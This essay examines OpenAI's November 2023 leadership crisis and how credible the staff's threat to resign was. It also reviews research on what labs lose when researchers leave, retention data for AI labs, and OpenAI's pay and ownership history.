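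Altman finally proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. OpenAI announced his return with this board late that night. Neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. The outgoing directors formally appointed their successors. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Sutskever signed the letter and also voted for the reinstatement.

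The signatories had written that they would leave unless all the directors resigned. D'Angelo, one of the four who had dismissed Altman, stayed on the board, and the staff went back to work. Evidently they cared much more about Altman's return than about the full list of conditions, and the board had some room to bargain even though nearly every employee had signed the letter.

### Would they have gone?

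Brockman, Pachocki and the researchers who resigned on Friday actually left, before there was a letter and before Microsoft had publicly offered them anything. But as well-known specialists they could expect other offers, while most of their colleagues could not be so sure of finding equally good work together. Microsoft's promise gave the rest of the staff the same kind of outside option.

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer had made the staff's threat to leave en masse much more credible. She said it gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back and "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the mission. Nadella described the same offer as a precaution. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes him as saying that he did not want the staff to form a separate company or "get picked off by these recruiters".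 He also said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees".

These two accounts are mostly compatible, because Nadella was describing his purpose and Toner the effect. He could have wanted everybody to stay at OpenAI and still have made it much easier for them to go. The claim that he was helping the board is harder to accept. Smith's message on Saturday was about supporting Altman, and Nadella sent it to Altman. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if they had gone "to our competition". On that ranking, Microsoft most wanted Altman back at OpenAI. A generous offer to the staff would help bring that about, and would cost Microsoft nothing if it worked.

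The staff's threat to leave depended on Microsoft's promise to hire them, so it matters whether Microsoft would have paid to do so. Reports put the cost of taking on the OpenAI team at about $25 billion. They disagree about whose estimate that was, but it was very probably Microsoft's. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) attributes it to "one of the co-founders". GeekWire, working from the court documents, describes it as Microsoft's own calculation, which Nadella confirmed in his deposition. The American Bazaar also reports that he testified that Microsoft made the estimate.

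Spread evenly over 770 employees, $25 billion comes to about $32 million each, but the largest shareholders would have received far more and many others far less. The reports also differ on what the money was for. GeekWire says it would have matched pay and unvested equity, while Gulf News says Microsoft would have acquired the shares of employees who moved. The difference would have mattered a great deal to staff who had been at OpenAI for years, because if Microsoft replaced only their unvested shares, they would have been left holding vested shares in a company whose staff had just left. Most people who signed on Monday had been assured of a job but had not seen a contract with a figure in it.

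Even at that price, Microsoft had strong reasons to keep its word. It had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and had agreed terms under which it could eventually receive $92 billion. Courthouse News reported that it also had customers to reassure. Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the machines on which OpenAI trained its models, so the new subsidiary would not have started from nothing. Gulf News reported that Musk's lawyers reminded the jury of Nadella's 2023 boast that "we have everything", in which he cited the people, the computing power and the data.

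Business Insider, however, reported in December 2023 that some employees called the threat a bluff. People who speak after a successful negotiation may play down how frightened or angry they were. But the claim is plausible, because most of these employees had chosen to work at a much smaller company than Microsoft, and many were about to sell shares.

The threat could have been credible even if employees were reluctant to join Microsoft. Each employee could rank three outcomes: Altman returns and everyone stays, the team moves to Microsoft, or the employee remains at an OpenAI that most colleagues have left. Almost everyone who signed presumably preferred the first. If the board refused, only the other two would remain, so the threat's credibility depended on how employees ranked them. Someone who dreaded working at Microsoft could still have preferred it to staying at OpenAI without most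 of their colleagues or a chief executive the staff would follow.

Whether an employee would have preferred to leave depended on how many colleagues actually left. If only fifty people had left by the end of the week, an employee could have stayed at a damaged but working company, kept unvested shares and waited for a new tender offer. If five hundred had left, staying would have looked foolish. The same employee could have carried out the threat in the second case but not the first, and might not have known on the Monday which it would be, so the directors could not have found out simply by asking.

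Had the board refused, the number of departures would most likely have fallen somewhere between a handful and 745. Enough senior researchers had already resigned, or told Altman that they would, to make losing a large part of the research staff a serious possibility, and Microsoft could have absorbed them. Nearly the whole company, including people in sales, operations and support, was much less likely to move to a firm that many of them did not want to join. But losing that many researchers might have been damaging enough for a board worried about OpenAI's research.

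### Reasons for signing

People signed the same letter for different reasons, only some of which would have led them to leave.

Loyalty to Altman and Brockman was the motive most likely to have led to resignations. Scott's email described employees who offered the two men their personal support, and the researchers who left on Friday quit for them without any assurance of success. The letter added little to the decision these people had already made.

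Money gave many others a strong reason to sign. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* notes that the dismissal coincided with the company's tender offer. The dismissal put that sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital at a valuation of $86 billion, at risk. It went ahead after Altman returned. Employees who mainly wanted to sell shares would have been keen to sign but reluctant to leave, because a walkout would have wrecked the company. Only a promise from Microsoft to cover their losses could have changed that.

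However, the size of a person's stake is a poor guide to what they did. Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk’s lawsuit* reports that Sutskever owned about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, yet he voted to dismiss Altman. If money had governed his decisions, he probably would not have started the process. It might still have influenced his reversal, since by then his wealth and his fear for the company both gave him a reason to bring Altman back.

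Toner said in 2024 that many employees had been afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. That fear would have been reasonable, because colleagues could see who had signed the letter, and as Altman's return became more likely, so did the chance that he would learn who had not. Toner was defending her own decision, and neither Sutskever nor Rosie Campbell, the safety employee who described her choice to the jury, gave fear as a reason. But people who fear their employer are unlikely to say so in public. If fear was common, the letter overstated the support for Altman, and the board could have expected fewer departures than signatures.

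Employees had reason to be angry at the board even without such pressure. The directors had removed a popular chief executive with a single sentence of explanation and, as the letter complained, had never provided written evidence for their allegations when asked. Nadella also said he could not get a straight answer from the directors, and he called their handling of the affair "amateur city". Some signatories might have accepted a full explanation, or a new board that investigated and then made its own decision about Altman. Because the letter combined the complaint about process with the demand for his return, the directors could not tell how many people would have settled for less.

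Others, like Sutskever, signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports that he deliberately avoided the internet over the weekend and did not know at first about the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans. He therefore changed his mind about the consequences of firing Altman, although he had learned nothing that cleared Altman of Sutskever's accusations against him.

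The letter's signatories threatened to go to Microsoft, but Campbell signed to prevent that, because she trusted Microsoft even less than OpenAI on safety. Her signature made the threat more convincing, and she hoped nobody would carry it out. She stayed after Altman's return and left about a year later, when OpenAI dissolved her team. She also told the jury that the replacement directors had worried her because they lacked the safety experience of the directors she had helped to remove.

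### Witnesses with a stake

Much of this evidence comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft. The trial ended with a ruling against Musk, according to a headline listed by KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics*. Hardly any of the witnesses were neutral. Microsoft was a defendant, and its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion when Nadella testified. Sutskever's shares had grown to about $7 billion. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats over the decision they described. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and Musk runs a competing lab.

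Witnesses with an interest in the result are most credible when they admit something that hurts them and least credible when they describe their own motives, which nobody can check. Nadella gained nothing by conceding that he had vetoed candidates for the board of a charity in which Microsoft had no vote, and his texts from the time support his account. Sutskever said that the board had rushed the process and that he had relied too readily on what Murati told him, which reflects badly on a decision he had wanted for a year. His claim that he was not concerned about his shares deserves less weight than either admission.

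It can be hard to get a consistent account even from one person, as Murati's case shows. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. She then agreed to replace Altman, and within two days was working to bring him back. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, judged that the documents she produced "mostly confuse her own story". Murati's explanation that she backed his return because she feared for the company would reconcile these actions, but a former executive also has reasons to make her conduct look more consistent than it was.

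The texts and emails are better evidence than memories because people wrote them before they knew how the crisis would end. They show, for example, that Microsoft was preparing the subsidiary by Saturday, well before the staff letter. But GeekWire notes that the documents came out as exhibits chosen to support Musk's case, so exchanges that would have helped the other side may be missing.

The witnesses' accounts show that some sincere and well-informed people signed for reasons other than a wish to leave, so the number of signatures cannot be read as a count of planned resignations. The accounts cannot establish how many employees would have left, because none of the witnesses saw a mass departure. A few signatories also cannot speak for more than seven hundred, because a reason like Campbell's might have been common among people who worked on safety and almost unknown elsewhere.

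### How signatures multiply

Signing a letter takes a minute and doesn't change the employee's job, salary or shares. If the board gives in, the employee loses nothing more. Signing early carries some risk, because a company can fire ten signatories, but the risk shrinks as the list grows, since no company can fire 700 of its 770 employees and carry on. An employee who leaves gives up unvested shares, may lose the chance to sell vested ones, and has to start again under a new employer, however many colleagues also leave. Those in the country on a work visa also need the new employer to sponsor them.

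The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by assuming that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. In his best-known example, the hundred people in a crowd have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop after one rioter. An observer would call the first crowd a mob and the second a peaceful gathering with one troublemaker, although they differ in only one person's threshold.

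An example with ten imaginary employees shows how an outside offer might work in the same way. Before the offer, each employee has the threshold for signing shown in the first row of the table. The offer makes signing feel a little safer, which lowers every threshold by one except that of employee A, who would sign anyway. The last row gives the number of colleagues who must have left before each employee would leave. This number is three higher than the employee's post-offer threshold for signing, because employees give up more by leaving than by signing.

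| Employee | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for signing, before the offer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold for signing, after the offer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Threshold for leaving, after the offer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Without the offer, A signs and nobody follows, because B and C each need to see two names. With the offer, one name is enough for B and C. Their signatures bring the total to three, which is enough for D and E. F and G follow once there are five names, H and I once there are seven, and J signs last. The offer raises the number of signatures from one to ten by making each employee slightly more willing to sign, without changing anyone's opinion of the chief executive.

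The real letter spread in a broadly similar way, from about 500 names to more than 700 in a day, after Microsoft had made its offer. The model does not prove that this was a cascade, because the count would also have risen quickly on Monday if hundreds of people had made up their minds independently over the weekend. But the reasons people gave fit a cascade well. Those who feared a collapse had more reason to sign as a collapse became more likely, and those who feared retaliation had more reason to sign as the list of non-signers grew shorter. When the letter had 745 names, only about 25 employees had not signed. The board could therefore learn much less about what the signers thought from the last hundred signatures than from the first hundred.

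Granovetter's simplest version gives everyone equal influence, but some people at OpenAI had more influence than others. Sutskever had helped to bring about the dismissal, so hesitating colleagues could see from his signature that the board was divided. His signature may have persuaded more of them to sign than a dozen names from a department they did not know.

The last row of the table shows the problem the directors faced. All ten employees have signed the letter, but A will leave only after three others have gone, and the rest are waiting for more departures than that. If the board refuses their demands, nobody leaves and the letter turns out to have been a bluff. But if three colleagues outside this group have already resigned, the same letter is followed by a mass departure. A leaves, which makes four departures, then B and C follow, which makes six, and this continues until all ten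 have left. At OpenAI, Brockman, Pachocki and several other researchers had resigned on the first night, so the board could not count on everyone waiting for somebody else to go first.

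## What a lab loses when researchers leave

OpenAI's employees never carried out their November 2023 threat to leave. *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, published by Sherwood News, reports that the data firm Live Data Technologies looked up the 702 people on a published version of the staff letter and could find only 41, about 6%, who had left by September 2024, though public profiles such as those on LinkedIn may not show every move. Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to 1,700. But the people who left that year included the chief scientist, the chief technology officer and the chief research officer. If a lab cannot replace such people, as the third premise of the retention argument holds, these few departures should have hurt OpenAI even though they barely affected its turnover.

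How much a lab loses when a researcher leaves depends on what the researcher takes along. Individual skill is what the person could do for any employer with similar equipment, and a lab can replace it by hiring somebody equally good. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down, such as a feel for which odd signals early in a training run predict failure. A successor can learn it during a handover or by repeating expensive mistakes. The habits of a team that has worked together for years take longer to rebuild. The lab still has its secrets, but a rival may now have them too, and hiring a successor doesn't change that. Investors and potential recruits may also lose confidence in a lab that well-known people are leaving.

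### Scientists who died or were expelled

Comparing a lab before and after a departure can mislead, because researchers often leave an employer that is already declining. Sudden deaths avoid this problem because they don't depend on how well the work is going. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identifies 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. It follows the stars' coauthors on medical school faculties (5,267 star-coauthor pairs) and compares them with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died.

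After a star scientist's death, the coauthors' yearly output of papers, weighted by how often scientists cite the journals, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The fall took three or four years to become statistically significant. Output fell by 12.2% for coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's, but coauthors at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere. Losing a heavily cited star did extra harm, but losing one with influence over research funding did not. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors mainly missed the star's ideas.

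A lasting loss of 5 to 12% would matter to an AI lab, but it would be far from a collapse. The delay may matter more, because in three years a lab can train several generations of models and may find new sources of ideas. Unlike a researcher who dies, one who joins a rival goes on having ideas there, so science as a whole loses less, but the former employer faces a stronger competitor.

Studies of inventors better reflect conditions in a company. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012. Eight years after an inventor's premature death, co-inventors were producing 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, and earning 4% less. The effect came from close-knit teams, which suggests that much of what was lost was the experience of working together.

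Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022), in *Filling the Gap*, found a similar but moderate loss after 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in Germany. The loss disappeared among collaborators who had the same employer as the inventor who died. These collaborators were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues argue that they can bargain for more resources and better conditions because the employer urgently needs somebody to continue the project and they know it best.

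For premise 3, this is encouraging for a lab that loses one person at a time, since companies seem to fill such gaps from within fairly well. It also means that each departure gives the people who stay more bargaining power. After a mass walkout, the lab can no longer fill the gaps this way.

The best-known evidence on sudden losses of many scientists comes from Nazi Germany. From 1933 the regime expelled Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from the universities, so some departments lost many of their members and others none. Allied bombing later destroyed facilities just as unevenly. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) used both shocks to compare the value of people and buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely departments typically differ), and the reduction persisted. Losing star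 scientists did much more damage than losing others. Losing 10% of its facilities cut a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not last.

Of these studies, this one is the closest to what OpenAI's board feared in 2023, and it supports the executives' side. However, universities under a dictatorship that was driving scientists abroad could hardly recruit equally good replacements, whereas an AI lab with money can hire from the whole world. According to a summary of the research on an LSE blog, the findings also may not carry over to recent decades, because science now relies much more on expensive equipment. This is especially true of AI, and a lab that still has its models and computing power can use them to attract new researchers.

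Some departures may make room for other researchers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more. They studied whole fields rather than employers, so a lab could gain in this way only if it hired the newcomers or gave its own junior staff the freedom to try other ideas.

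### Stock analysts who changed banks

The standard evidence on what a rival gains, which the studies of deaths cannot show, comes from Wall Street. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Its stars were analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine, which polls professional money managers, ranked among the best in the industry. The performance of stars who changed banks fell by about 20% on average and was still below its old level five years later.

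The average hides large differences, which Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, set out:

| How the analyst moved | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker capabilities | One of the steepest declines |
| Alone, without teammates | One of the steepest declines |
| To a bank with equivalent capabilities | A decline lasting two years |
| To a bank with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
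| With teammates | No significant decline |

Much of what made these analysts stars evidently belonged to their employers, including research assistants, data and a sales force. This weakens the retention argument, because the rival gains less than the old employer fears and the old employer keeps part of what made the star productive. But researchers who move between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are joining a lab of similar strength, so if they are like the analysts, their performance should dip for two years at most. If OpenAI's teams had moved to Microsoft together, the conditions would have been close to those under which the analysts' performance did not fall.

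Moving as a group does not guarantee success. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity operation took 70 professionals with him to County NatWest, the American securities arm of a British bank. According to Groysberg and colleagues, most of the stars among them had left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there. Inventors seem to have fared better. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who moved together after their employer went bankrupt became more productive.

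The ranking also depends partly on reputation among clients, so an analyst who moves to a less prestigious bank could lose votes despite doing equally good work. A model's performance on a test depends much less on the reputation of the people who trained it.

Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in an earlier paper with a similar title, found that the announcement of a star analyst's departure from one of these banks neither raised nor lowered the bank's value. The hiring bank's share price fell by 0.74% on average, perhaps because investors thought it had overpaid.

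More recent evidence on AI workers suggests the opposite. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced moves between firms from 2010 to 2022 in a database of about 535 million employment records. They treated a firm as central if AI workers came to it from other well-connected firms. When a firm's centrality rose by one standard deviation, its market value including debt was about 2.3% higher the next year, after adjusting for the size of its AI workforce and its assets. A promising firm may attract both workers and investors, so the link need not be causal. The sample also includes banks, retailers and car makers, and it ends just as ChatGPT was released. Still, the result suggests that investors value a company's ability to attract AI staff.

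### Three sets of departures

Recent departures from AI labs have no control group. Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have done if the leaders who left had stayed, and any later success may depend on work they finished before leaving.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, left in May 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic in August. On 25 September, chief research officer Bob McGrew, vice president of research Barret Zoph and Mira Murati announced they were leaving. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Only one person is left from this iconic photo*, noted that of four executives pictured together in March 2023, only Sam Altman was still actively working at the company, since Greg Brockman was on leave. Altman said he would not "pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt".

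OpenAI had successors ready. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) reports that Altman named Mark Chen to lead research and Jakub Pachocki as chief scientist. Business Insider reported that McGrew stayed for two months to hand over to Chen. Investors put $6.6 billion into the company the following week at a valuation of $157 billion, and in December it previewed o3, which did much better than its predecessor on hard reasoning problems. The departing leaders had surely contributed to o3, and the investors had been negotiating before Murati resigned. But the case fits the German evidence that an employer can fill senior positions from within when people leave a few at a time and hand over their work.

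OpenAI's work on long-term AI safety may have suffered much more than the rest of the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, said that nearly half of the 30 or so people working on it had left. Those roughly 15 people were less than 1% of the workforce but about half of the company's expertise on the subject. OpenAI's later success in building models does not show that it replaced them.

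The gains to other labs are hard to identify. Leike and Schulman strengthened Anthropic, but Schulman stayed only about six months before joining Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded. Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion by the time Murati resigned, according to Fortune (2024). The funding shows how much investors trusted him, but it doesn't show what he could build without OpenAI's staff and computers.

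Meta's 2025 hiring campaign tested how much a rich company could gain by recruiting from many rivals at once. OODA Loop reports that Mark Zuckerberg often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The recruits included Ruoming Pang from Apple and Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the unit's chief scientist. Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff because, he said, this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He also said that employees were staying anyway. OpenAI lost several researchers and released GPT-5 only weeks later, in August 2025.

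More than a year on, the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This counts against the idea that a rival can take over a lab's lead by hiring some of its best people. Meta had ample money and computing power, but its recruits came from several companies and had to learn to work together. The result does not prove that they were a poor investment, because Meta might have been further behind without them.

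Thinking Machines Lab was much more exposed. Most of its founders had come from OpenAI, and in January 2026 two of them, Zoph and Luke Metz, returned. Zoph was the chief technology officer, and Murati replaced him with Soumith Chintala, who had co-created the programming framework PyTorch at Meta. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way*, an automated tally of publicly reported moves, counts six researchers who left the company by August 2026, four of them for OpenAI. Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, resigned that July.

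Six departures would be barely noticeable at OpenAI, but a start-up with a few dozen researchers has few people who can step into a founder's job. When Zoph returned, OpenAI regained a research leader it had lost 16 months earlier, but it employs so many researchers that outsiders cannot tell how much the returning ones have added. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) says the Thinking Machines founders had spent an average of three to four years at OpenAI and argues that such turnover deprives every leading lab of "significant operational understanding". That is plausible, but job dates do not measure understanding, and people who return may bring some of it back.

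### Which labs are gaining staff

Most published figures on retention come from firms with something to sell. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, compiled the most widely quoted ones with Beacon AI, a tracking platform it promotes in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). Zeki Data, a British talent data company, gave its latest analysis exclusively to Fortune, which reported it in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Both firms benefit when employers worry about losing staff. Zeki used public information to count 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, so it may have missed some.

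| Lab | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires for each person who left (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not given |

The first column better shows whether people stay. It gives the share of recruits still with the company at the end of their second year, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025). If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI's 67% means that it lost about 18% of a group of recruits each year, and Anthropic's 80% means that it lost about 11%. Leading labs therefore continually replace a good part of their workforce, and they keep producing better models.

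The ratio of hires to leavers mostly reflects how fast a lab is growing. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and each loses 100 in a year. If one hires 200 people and the other 1,000, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 10 to 1, although researchers were equally likely to leave either lab. The ratio also varies widely between sources. For Meta, Zeki reports three hires per leaver, and Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cites SignalFire's figure of two for engineers. People in AI's figures, which cover only research scientists, work out to slightly less than one. A board that hears a single ratio from an executive should ask which jobs it covers and over what period.

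Figures on where people go bear more directly on premise 2. Nolan reports that of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI, a total of 60%. Fortune (2025) cited SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Those ratios date from 2025, when Anthropic was hiring rapidly and had fewer people to lose, which explains part of the imbalance.

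DeepMind has lost researchers behind its most famous work, including 13 of the 29 who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In June 2026, within a day of each other, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, joined OpenAI. DeepMind still has a leading model, but only a few months have passed since these two departures. Specialists in language models made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those it hired. Because it was hiring about two people for each one who left, it may still have gained such specialists overall.

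Protecting secrets can also make researchers harder to keep. In 2025 DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers so that competitors could not benefit from them. Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists, who build their reputations by publishing. If they are right, the embargo may have encouraged some of the researchers behind those papers to join competitors.

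Leading positions are less secure in AI than in the wider economy. Among American firms, Li and colleagues found that 72.6% of the most central tenth in the AI network stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network of other workers. An executive who warns that a lab could lose its place is therefore describing a fairly common event. But the same turnover shows that firms outside the leading group can enter it, so a lab that falls behind may also recover.

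### When AI does the research

All of this evidence comes from a time when people did nearly all the research, as they no longer do at the leading labs. In October 2026, Infobae reported from an Anthropic securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level. The human share is probably far below a tenth, since at a full tenth each engineer would have been writing over four times as much by hand as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company sells Claude and was about to list its shares, so it had reasons to publish impressive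 numbers, but the direction of change is clear.

On one reading, this weakens premise 3. A lab that can assign a departing engineer's work to another copy of Claude needs fewer people and can lose more of them. It may also lose less tacit knowledge, because an engineer who directs an AI system has to write down instructions and corrections, which the lab can keep for a successor.

On the other reading, the few people who choose the questions and judge the results matter more. Suppose 100 researchers share a lab's work equally. Losing five reduces its output by about 5% until it replaces them. Now suppose AI does most of the work and ten of the researchers direct it. If five of those ten leave, the lab loses half its capacity to direct research, and the AI will carry out a bad research plan as quickly as a good one. If the other 90 still work at the lab and understand its systems, some of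 them can take over. If the lab has let them go because it no longer needed their labour, it will have to look for successors at its competitors.

Evidence from the wider technology industry supports the second reading. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) describes companies relying on senior engineers who work with AI, and reports that large firms have cut entry-level hiring by about 65% since 2019. The bottleneck is now reviewing code rather than writing it, and the most senior engineers earn as much as directors or more. The report warns that companies could run short of leaders in five to ten years because they are no longer training beginners. SignalFire invests in the kind of small, senior teams the report favours, and its figures for large firms do not cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

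Neither prediction has fully come true at the labs. According to Zeki's figures, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing faster than its rivals', so while it reports so much automation, it has also been adding people who could step in. Top researchers have also kept their bargaining power. Curi wrote in October that they were in "extraordinarily short supply" and had enormous leverage over their employers. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep them.

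Automation also changes what researchers give up by leaving. Labs use internal models stronger than the ones they sell, and a departing researcher loses access to them. Someone who moves to another leading lab will find a comparable system. Someone who leaves for a start-up may discover how much the old employer had contributed to their work. One analyst learned this after moving from Merrill Lynch to a smaller bank and spending three days chasing information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in an hour.

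## Pay, ownership and contracts designed to keep staff

OpenAI's founders feared losing staff to a rival before they had announced the organisation. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman emailed Musk that DeepMind was about to give everyone "massive counteroffers" to "try to kill it". He wanted to respond by raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

Raising pay is a cheap way to keep a dozen people, but as OpenAI grew, its leaders turned to ownership. They cited the need to attract and retain staff both when they created a profit-making company in 2019 and when they reorganised it in 2025. Both times they also wanted capital for computing power. Because shares can attract investors as well as employees, a change that mostly helped to raise capital can easily be credited to the need for staff, or the reverse.

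### From salaries to shares

Altman's first proposal to Musk, in May 2015, was a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". A month later he suggested giving researchers shares in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he then ran. They might become rich, but their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk objected that adding Y Combinator stock to a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. According to his testimony in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman also gave early employees equity interests of his own, worth a multiple of the $3.75 million he had donated.

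In February 2016, Brockman told Musk that the founding team now earned $275,000 a year, $100,000 more than their first offers. In return, OpenAI had asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Musk told Brockman to raise pay further, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

At that point OpenAI mainly needed people. Sutskever told Musk the same month that AI still lacked key ideas, which come from top people, and that large computer clusters helped but mattered less. By July 2017 he was asking for 5,000 specialised processors instead of 600, and he thought AGI might take almost $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted to expand the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020, but even at $500,000 each, 200 people would cost only $100 million a year. OpenAI (2024) published many of these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI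 for-profit*, with a timeline that attributes the move towards a for-profit to the cost of computing and does not mention pay. Yet in January 2018 Brockman wrote, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp."

The wish to keep staff also counted against Tesla as a possible owner of OpenAI. Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla with an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which would have met much of its need for capital. But according to OpenAI, "our team did not want to work at Tesla". The staff's preference may not have been decisive, since OpenAI published this account to discredit Musk's lawsuit and its founders had also objected to giving him control of AGI.

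Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman during the negotiations that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied in September 2017 that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual". This was a sensible reason not to rely on resignations to restrain an owner with absolute control. But they did not anticipate what happened in November 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave together and a board that included Sutskever backed down.

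In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, "attracting and retaining talented people", and AI supercomputers. A nonprofit has no shares to give employees, but the new company could offer them "startup-like equity", with a cap on how much each holder could receive. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control.

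The need for talent explains why OpenAI gave employees stakes better than it explains why OpenAI brought in outside investors. OpenAI LP had about 100 employees. Paying each of them $1 million a year for a decade would have cost $1 billion, a tenth of the roughly $10 billion that OpenAI then expected to need for computing and talent. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) gives that estimate and puts the nonprofit's cash donations at $137 million, which would have covered those wages for little more than a year. A charity would have struggled to match rivals' pay, but computing accounted for most of the gap between OpenAI's funds and its expected needs. Shares also let a company compete for staff while saving its cash for computers.

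OpenAI's later accounts mostly give the cost of computing as the main reason for its for-profit structure. An OpenAI speaker told a Stanford audience that it would be better to remain a nonprofit until the mission was complete, but that data centres cost too much (STVP, 2024). Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, describes the founders as wanting both top talent and large sums of money. OpenAI (2025) also gave both reasons in its counterclaims against Musk, citing "astronomical increases" in demand for computing and the rising cost of keeping scarce researchers.

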